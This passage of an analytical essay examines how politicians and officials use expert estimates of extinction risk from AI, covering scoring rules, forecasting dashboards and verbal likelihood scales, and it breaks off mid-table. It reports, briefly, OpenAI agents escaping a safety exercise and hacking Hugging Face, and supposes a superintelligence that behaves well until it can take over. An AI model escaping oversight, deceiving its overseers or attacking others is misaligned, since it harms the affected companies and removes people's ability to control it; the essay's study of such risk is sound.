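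The same 10–20% estimate seems to have reached the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* reports that a researcher told senators the figure is not an exaggeration, but it describes the event as "catastrophic AI outcomes" rather than extinction. An AI system wrote that summary, which carries a warning that the system makes mistakes, so the software may have introduced the broader term, not the researcher.

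Hubinger's "more than 10%" cannot have prompted the ban, because Sanders announced it five days before Hubinger's post. In an August letter, Sanders reminded three companies that they had said they would stop if their systems became too risky to control (*Sanders calls for AI development pause*, Axios, 2026). *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reports that his September announcement also mentioned an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

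The posts are more likely to have influenced the Senate briefing, which *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported the day after they appeared. But Sanders had held a similar panel in April and could have been planning another for weeks. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Because the meeting was private, outsiders can't check whether anyone mentioned a probability or asked what that probability covered.

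*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill, written by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The ban depends on what a system can do, so it would be the same whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. Even a supporter who judged the probability, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, used words rather than a number, calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path.

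Sanders returned to the subject in a Senate speech after the November elections. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a real possibility" that AI could threaten humanity's existence and that he would rather be "safe than sorry". His argument requires only that the risk isn't negligible.

His use of Hinton's 10–20% therefore looks mainly symbolic. The evidence is stronger that experts changed how he saw the problem. In February, loss of control was one of his many worries and his remedy was to stop building data centres, but by September he wanted to ban superintelligence. He credits conversations with Hinton and others for his fears. Nothing in these speeches suggests that a percentage persuaded him more than the words "a real chance" did.

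### Donald Trump, J.D. Vance and other politicians

On 14 September, six days after Hubinger's post, President Donald Trump described himself as the "Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes the hoax he had in mind, "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World", with robots marching into cities. Trump was denying a certainty that Hubinger had not claimed, since putting the chance of extinction at a little over 10% means thinking humanity will probably survive the decade.

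Trump's reasons had little to do with probability. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he asked why company heads would want rules that could cripple their own businesses, and argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. A week later, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he attributed the warnings to "the same people" who had predicted doom before. Basu notes that Trump had favoured faster AI development from the start, so he was attacking the warnings in support of a position he already held, just as Sanders had quoted Hinton in support of his own.

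The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This was less than four weeks after the Anthropic posts, but the timing alone doesn't show that an extinction estimate contributed to the decision. By then Trump had also heard calls for oversight from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI's agents had hacked another company.

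Vice President J.D. Vance is unusual in having confirmed that he read a forecast. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and he worried that China would carry on. Safety had not been his priority before he read the scenario either. In February, two months before it came out, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. There is no sign that reading the scenario changed his policy.

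Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, acted on the danger without using a number. In a speech in October 2023, he quoted the statement on extinction and announced an AI Safety Institute, but he also called loss of control an unlikely and extreme case and said that people need not lose sleep over it yet. This looks like conceptual use of expert opinion, since a public body would now study a subject that governments had treated as science fiction.

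Members of the US Congress reacted strongly to the September posts but rarely to the 10% figure. None of the lawmakers quoted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) mentions it. Some wanted a special session or a "kill switch" law. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This lawmaker rejected the warning rather than ignoring it, but gave no reason for thinking the danger was smaller.

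*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April as taking "a turn toward the existential". The members also discussed AI-made pornography and chatbots that handle government data. Some members had been worried for months before the roundtable. To show that a risk figure had changed how members saw AI, a researcher would need to ask them what changed their views and when.

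### What official documents contain

Planning documents are a better place than speeches to look for officials using figures to make decisions, because speeches are meant to persuade. The British government's National Risk Register places possible disasters on a grid of likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition puts the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5–25%. It lists AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for long-running problems that the register describes in words and leaves off the grid.

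Hubinger's estimate would be hard to place in these bands. If it were exactly 10% over ten years with a constant hazard, the chance within five years would be 5.1%, which is in the same band as a pandemic. But Hubinger thinks the present risk is low, so his five-year figure could be far smaller and fall in a lower band. An official would have to ask him for that figure or make one up.

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act required expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years, including separate likelihoods for the most worrying threats where experts could credibly provide them. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024.

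RAND covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Scientists can use the geological record to estimate how often asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions occur. RAND had no such record for AI and described in words how it might cause a catastrophe or make other threats worse. RAND also concluded that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. An official can cite that trend to justify more attention, but can't use it in a calculation like the one for the dam.

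In this case, Congress asked for a numerical estimate, but the analysts judged that they couldn't responsibly supply one. The law allowed them to decline, so officials had no figure to reject.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than thirty countries backed, also describes the risk of loss of control mostly in words. It says that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. This summary is accurate and keeps readers from mistaking one person's guess for a consensus. But "likely enough to deserve attention" could describe a 1% risk or a 40% risk, and a finance ministry might respond to these very differently.

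### Why officials set a figure aside

Often nobody in government has the job of responding to an estimate. A flood estimate goes to a flood agency, but an estimate of extinction from AI could concern departments of defence, commerce, science or homeland security, and each can assume that another will handle it. The anonymous Democrat quoted by Solender wanted a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to learn the subject in depth. Other members privately objected that such a committee would clash with existing ones over jurisdiction. The department proposed by Sanders and Casar would take responsibility for the problem, but their bill has little chance in the present Congress.

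Officials also lack a threshold for acting on estimates of extinction risk from AI. No government has set one, so an official who revises an estimate from 2% to 10% has no procedure to start. In asteroid monitoring, the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies governments when the calculated chance of an impact passes 1%. It did so in January 2025, when the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 passed that level.

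An estimate may cover a longer period than an official's term. If the hazard is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means a 4.1% chance during a four-year presidency and a 2.1% chance during a two-year term in the House of Representatives. More than half of the risk falls to a successor, while the drawbacks of slowing an industry down would be felt at once. If the hazard is rising, as Hubinger's remarks imply, even less of the risk falls within the present term, although decisions made now may determine how large it becomes. Elections further shorten the period officials plan for. When the September warnings appeared, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and many Democrats were already talking about AI as something to deal with in 2027.

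Because experts disagree, officials can quote whichever estimate supports the policy they want, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% to justify doing nothing or Hinton's 10–20% to justify a ban.

Disagreement about a risk matters to a decision only if the competing estimates lead to different actions. Suppose repairing a dam is worth the cost to a council if it lowers the chance of failure by more than three percentage points, and repairs would leave a 1% risk. The council then has reason to pay if the present risk is above 4%. It doesn't need to find out which of two engineers is right if they estimate the risk at 5% and 20%, but it does if they estimate 2% and 5%, because only the higher figure would justify repairs. A government that hasn't worked out what level of risk would justify a policy can't tell whether a disagreement about the risk matters to its decision.

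## The case against using these figures in policy, and the replies

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no published estimate of the risk of extinction from AI gives a government good reason to trust it. They object to governments using these estimates to restrict what people may do, but not to researchers making them or companies using them. A government that restricts people owes them an explanation, they argue, and officials can explain a forecast only as well as the forecaster has. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models that anyone can download. People who would have used those models would lose something now because of a danger they may reasonably not believe in.

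### What a probability can rest on

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a reliable model or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction estimates have none of these.

Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Their estimate for one driver might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in the same way, using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

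Scientists can model the risk from asteroids well. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk of extinction from AI depends on technology and politics instead of physics. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by estimating how much the brain uses, but even if they were right, they still wouldn't know whether people could control the AI.

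The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the persuasion tournament of 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

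Price replies that the difference between these estimates and ordinary ones is a matter of degree. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large trials to cite either, and officials often have to work with rough expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore every risk that lacks statistics. It is a weaker defence of the extinction estimates, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the parts they were worried about and, as Price acknowledges, AI researchers are much further from the machines they fear.

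### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters can sometimes earn trust without explaining their methods, if enough of their earlier forecasts have turned out well. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, so a hundredfold disagreement changes the score by only about 0.0001. On an ordinary question, saying 61% instead of 60% about something that does happen improves the score by 0.008, about eighty times as much. A forecaster who exaggerates every rare danger can therefore still get a better overall score than a rival by being slightly more accurate on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election.

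Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard the exaggeration is to detect. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and the difference in their scores on those questions is tiny compared with the variation due to luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer around a trillion questions for us to be 95% sure that F would outscore G. The number falls to around a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened.

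Their conclusion that nobody could detect such an error from a track record is too strong. F and G answer different questions in the thought experiment, and most of those questions have nothing to do with rare events. A more direct test is to take 300 unrelated events to which a forecaster gave 1% and count how many happened. If 1% was right, about three should have happened, and the chance that none did is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If the true chance was 0.01%, very probably none happened. A few hundred questions could therefore reveal a hundredfold exaggeration, though checking a forecast of 0.01% this way would take about 30,000. Nobody can run the test on extinctions, and a forecaster who passed it on floods and coups might still be wrong about AI.

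Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to report a number from the higher end of the range. If a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1%, but reporting the average, 3.4%, gives the best expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what most people mean by a belief. For a decision, though, the average is the right number, because a one-in-three chance of a 10% risk already amounts to a 3.3% risk.

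### Who has been right about AI so far

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, which come often enough for forecasters to build a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

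Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, counted his own forecasts among the mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

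These results count against treating superforecasters as the safest authority on AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they write that anyone who uses the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. But the misses are not independent. Todd attributes many of his own to a single mistake, doubting that a recent speed-up would last, and other forecasters who shared that doubt would have been too low on nearly every test. Although they underestimated what AI would be able to do, most of them were right that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

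An extinction estimate depends on both kinds of judgement. Leaving aside weaker systems, the chance that AI causes extinction is

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction | superintelligence)

Todd's comparison tests skill at estimating something like the first factor, the chance that superintelligence arrives. Suppose a superforecaster puts that chance at 30% this century and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 1%, for a total of 0.3%. If the first number should have been 90%, the total rises to 0.9%. A company head who was right about the 90% might put the second factor at 30%, for a total of 27%. No test of mathematics or programming can show which of them is right about the second factor, which accounts for most of their disagreement.

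Experts' answers suggest how much the speed of AI progress matters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who had expected slow progress and now expects rapid progress might therefore raise their estimate about fivefold. That is a large change, but it is much smaller than the gap between the lowest and highest published figures.

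### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Forecasts of extinction can't be scored in time to be useful, so the Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to collect forecasts of smaller disasters. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a public dashboard of forecasts by leading AI models. Each week the models search the web and submit probabilities with short reasons.

The table shows the first published results, from 10 September 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The AI figures are medians across four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The human figures are the expert panel's answers to similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe is again an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so none of these numbers is the probability of extinction.

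| | Within 12 months | By end of 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, according to AI models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, according to experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, according to AI models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, according to experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The columns also show that a constant hazard is a poor assumption here. At the rate implied by 0.01% in a year, the chance by 2050 would be about 0.2% rather than 6%, so the estimates put nearly all of the danger in later years.

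The smaller disasters that AIRO covers include cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes. Each level of severity combines deaths, illness and economic damage, and one level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. A newspaper would be wrong to report the chance of reaching that level as the chance of 100,000 deaths, because illness and economic damage also count towards it.

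People can check forecasts of smaller disasters within a few years. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event does happen, the experts and superforecasters gave one chance in four that it will come by 2031. (At AIRO's exchange rate, 50 deaths are worth about $110 million, so the two halves of that question describe disasters of very different sizes.)

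It is less clear how much can be learned about large disasters from small ones. Small asteroids are informative because large ones obey the same physics. A count of smaller AI accidents would help in the same way if an AI catastrophe were an ordinary accident on a huge scale. But if the catastrophe came from a superintelligence that behaved well until it could take over, there might be few accidents to count. Small disasters could even make a large one less likely, since some of the panel's forecasters expected early warnings to lead governments to impose protective rules. The forecasters' answers also show that the risk of a small disaster and the risk of a large one are separate questions. Superforecasters were more worried than the experts about the 50-death event, though in the tournament they had put the probability of extinction far lower than the AI experts did.

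Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies as much to AI forecasters as to human ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026, but that test used questions that have answers. The models may also be repeating what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models one of the AI Impacts questions about extinction or disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo published surveys and other training data, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts. His models had no web access and answered a different question from AIRO's, so the study isn't a test of AIRO.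 But AIRO's models can look up other people's forecasts, so their agreement should not count as four independent opinions.

Even an institute that specialises in precise forecasting questions altered Dario Amodei's 25% estimate. The second sentence of its launch announcement gives the figure as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but Amodei had specified neither extinction nor a time horizon.

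### Whether a policy can avoid the guess

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". A government that lets companies build more powerful AI is betting that the benefits outweigh the dangers, even if no official writes down a probability. She thinks the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

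Narayanan and Kapoor themselves guess at the likelihood of an unprecedented event. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident about this if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is high.

The comment exposes a bias in Narayanan and Kapoor's rule. Repairs to the dam cost $3 million and leave a 1% chance of a $100 million failure. If the present risk is 1% or less, the council wastes the $3 million. If it is 20%, repairs prevent an expected loss of $19 million, and a council that declines them is $16 million worse off. The repairs fail the rule, as buying insurance does, because they don't pay if the risk is negligible. Yet a council that had no idea where the risk lay between negligible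 and 20% would have good reason to make them.

Restricting AI differs from repairing a dam because nobody knows what it would cost or whether it would work. Another reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and p(doom) doesn't measure that. Conditional forecasts come closer. In AIRO's models, for example, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42 if AI capabilities in six months' time are at the high end of the forecast range. But progress might be slow because the technology is difficult or because a government has intervened, and the risk may differ between the two cases.

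Grace doesn't want governments to act on the exact survey numbers either, and thinks the best response is often more careful analysis, done urgently. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore the aggregate numbers altogether, though they praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning. They disagree with Grace mainly about whether the respondents know more than officials do.

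### Who has to prove what

Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species, he uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which is roughly one in 10 million flights, based on about 100,000 flights a day and three accidents a year. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, is 38,000 times higher. A risk per flight is hardly comparable to a risk over most of a century, but even divided equally among the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year.

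Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that 0.38% is as baseless as any other estimate. They compare arguments from tiny chances of enormous losses to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. But they don't claim to know that the risk is below one in 10 million. Under Price's standard, somebody could ignore the risk only if they were confident it was that low, after allowing for the chance of being wrong. A low estimate, or no estimate, is therefore enough to justify taking the danger seriously.

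A numerical estimate of catastrophic risk isn't enough to justify any particular law. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions treat errors. An emergency room admits many people who aren't having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants to treat warnings about AI as an emergency room treats chest pain, so he puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss them. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict people's freedom, as a court puts it on the prosecution. Each standard suits different measures. A government needs little evidence to pay for research or ask companies for safety reports, but much more to halt a technology that a billion people use.

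The mathematician Timothy Gowers acted on the emergency-room standard, with little personal sacrifice. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1 is also a guess, and nobody has shown that mathematicians can achieve it. But the result is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so he doesn't need to settle on a p(doom).

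### Numbers as a way to start the discussion

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and broadcaster Tim Harford (2026) doubts that the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to begin talking about regulation. People also make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and such predictions may not help anyone make a decision. Even an accurate forecast can address the wrong question. Harford thinks the planners at one mainframe manufacturer should have hired a science-fiction writer, because they carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

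*AI 2027* is close to what Harford recommends, but newspapers still reduced it to a date. The mainframe planners would also have needed some idea of how likely the laptops were before closing a factory. Harford's point is stronger as advice to consider how AI might cause a disaster before considering the probability. Officials can then ask how likely each step is, whereas starting with estimates of 10% and 1% leaves them little to discuss except whom to believe.

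He is also less critical of forecasts that have deadlines and observable outcomes, and he cites AIRO with approval. He reports its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, although the figure at launch was 6%. The dashboard changes weekly, so he may have been quoting a later figure, but he gives no date that would let readers check.

Narayanan and Kapoor share Valentine's worry that people will trust these percentages because they resemble better-tested ones, and add that policymakers can mistake an expert's vague fear for a measurement. They prefer the 2023 statement on extinction because it gives no number, and call it "admirably blunt" though they disagree with it. But that statement gives no evidence either, and it persuades people mainly because of who signed it. If Hubinger had left the percentage out of his post, every headline would still have included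 his job title.

A number also makes a disagreement easier to find. When Lina Khan headed the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same figure very differently, since they would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known that she meant a 15% chance of disaster.

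## Official scales for stating likelihood, and how well they work

Lina Khan could call herself an optimist and mean a 15% chance of disaster because "optimist" has no agreed numerical meaning. Some organisations that regularly state likelihoods have tried to define their terms in advance. Intelligence agencies and the IPCC choose a word for a judgement and publish a table of the percentage range each word stands for. Astronomers who watch for dangerous asteroids start with a calculated probability and attach standard wording to it.

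### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The State Department official was taken aback, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds.

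Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had worked on the sentence together and believed they agreed, so Kent began to wonder whether they had also disagreed, without knowing it, about the 28 estimates they had issued before it.

Sherman Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart matching phrases to odds. They first tried to assign odds to eleven phrases, but found that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started with the numbers and used only five steps between impossibility and certainty. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6.

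They left the word "possible" off the chart and reserved it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. They also ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", because the adjectives suggest odds without giving any. Their rule for "possible" would suit some statements about AI. RAND's analysts, for example, described the risk from AI in words because they had no record of past cases from which to estimate odds, and Kent wanted to keep "possible" for situations like that.

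Kent's colleagues resisted the chart. He called his opponents "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully graded meaning however hard the writer tries to convey it. Kent gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages in two of its main report series, according to a history published by the CIA, but the American agencies eventually settled on a table of words.

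### The American and British tables

The current US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that binds all US intelligence agencies. The British scale is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table below compares both with the IPCC's terms, as reproduced by GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports.

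| Meaning | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Strong expectation | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| More likely than not | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Near the middle | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
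| Less likely than not | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Strong doubt | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Nearly impossible | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one, although the two governments share intelligence.

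The tables are least useful for rare catastrophes. An American analyst who agreed with the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would have no phrase for it, because the lowest range starts at 1%. A British analyst could write "remote chance", but the same phrase would cover the AI researchers' 5% and a risk of one in a billion. A council deciding whether to repair a dam would need to know whether the chance of failure was 5% or one in a billion.

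The British government says its analysts use words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, to show how well founded a judgement is and how easily it might change. Christiano gave an informal rating of this kind in 2023 when he warned that his probabilities had "0.5 significant figures". American analysts may also state their confidence, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember "high" and "attack".

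### Whether analysts follow the tables

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested the American ranges and an older British table on about 25 British analysts. The analysts rated how well different percentages fit each phrase. The best-fitting percentages fell within the American range 53% of the time and within the older British range 56%. For most phrases, though, their usage was closer to the American table than to the older British one.

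Ho and colleagues also built a table from the ratings of 34 Canadian analysts, assigning each phrase the percentages it described better than any other phrase did. The British analysts' numbers agreed with this table 79% of the time. That is a large improvement, though the samples were small and wide ranges have an advantage in such a test because more numbers fall within them.

The answers were worst for rare events. On average, the Canadians thought 23% best fitted "remote chance" and the British thought 17% did, far above the 1–5% in the American table. The answers varied widely, so a few very high ones may have raised the averages. But the respondents were professionals, and if some of them take "remote chance" to mean one in five, a minister could too.

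The test measured how analysts use the words by habit, without the table beside them, so it can't show how well they write when an editor enforces the table. It also didn't cover the current British table, whose ranges the government chose with the help of academic research.

### The IPCC's two scales

Climate scientists also rate the strength of the evidence separately from the chance of the event. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) bases confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees. Writers state confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and use the likelihood terms only for uncertainty they can express as a probability, based on statistics, models or expert judgement.

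Unlike American intelligence analysts, IPCC writers often put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. For example, they called the 1.5°C forecast behind the "twelve years" headlines "likely" and added "high confidence". A reader who knows the scales learns that the chance is at least 66% and that the evidence is strong. Other readers could reasonably take "high confidence" as a stronger version of "likely". Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that critics have found the scales unclear and their use inconsistent, and that the IPCC had not updated the system since 2010.

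The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on almost 11,000 people in 24 countries, in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the probability they thought the writers intended, with a lower and an upper limit. One group could consult the IPCC's conversion table, while the other saw the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

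Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that 27% of answers matched the official meaning when readers had the separate table, and 40% did when the range was in the sentence. In every sample, people's numbers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the range beside the word doubled the share of correct answers for the most extreme terms and made people in different countries agree more.

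Most answers were still wrong even when the range was a few words away. Budescu suspects that people let their own views of the climate affect their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they were asking what the writers meant. If he is right, better wording can solve only part of the problem. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is absurd may read "a 10% chance" and remember that the writer considered it very improbable.

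Budescu wants the IPCC to print a range every time it uses a likelihood term, and to move the boundaries closer to ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues derived such boundaries from the answers of Americans who had seen the words alone. Their range for "very likely" began at 65% or 75%, depending on the method. Between 40% and 50% of British and Australian answers matched the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's. The disadvantage is that the same phrase would describe a 75% chance and a 95% chance. Budescu would let writers narrow the printed range when their evidence allows it, which would preserve the difference for readers who look at the numbers.

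Two IPCC authors disagreed about the study by Verma and colleagues. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider it carefully, but N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change the current terms, arguing that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms, because the members of Sherman Kent's board had not objected to "serious possibility" either, although they disagreed widely about what it meant.

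Two phrases for the same low probability can also give readers different impressions of how much scientists agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. When a text called an outcome "unlikely", people thought scientists agreed less about it than when the text gave it "a small probability". The IPCC recommends phrases like "unlikely". A writer who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may therefore suggest that experts are divided when they agree that the risk is small.

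### The Torino scale

The planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised the scale that astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is, and an international conference in Turin adopted it in 1999. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the energy the collision would release. An asteroid with a 1% chance of destroying a small area is level 3, and one with the same chance of devastating a region is level 4. The top three levels are for collisions that are certain to happen.

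In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale, still the highest rating ever given, when the calculated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2029 rose to 2.7%. Further observations ruled out the collision. In 2005 Binzel and his colleagues reworded the scale but did not change how ratings are calculated.

| Level | Heading in 1999 | Heading from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
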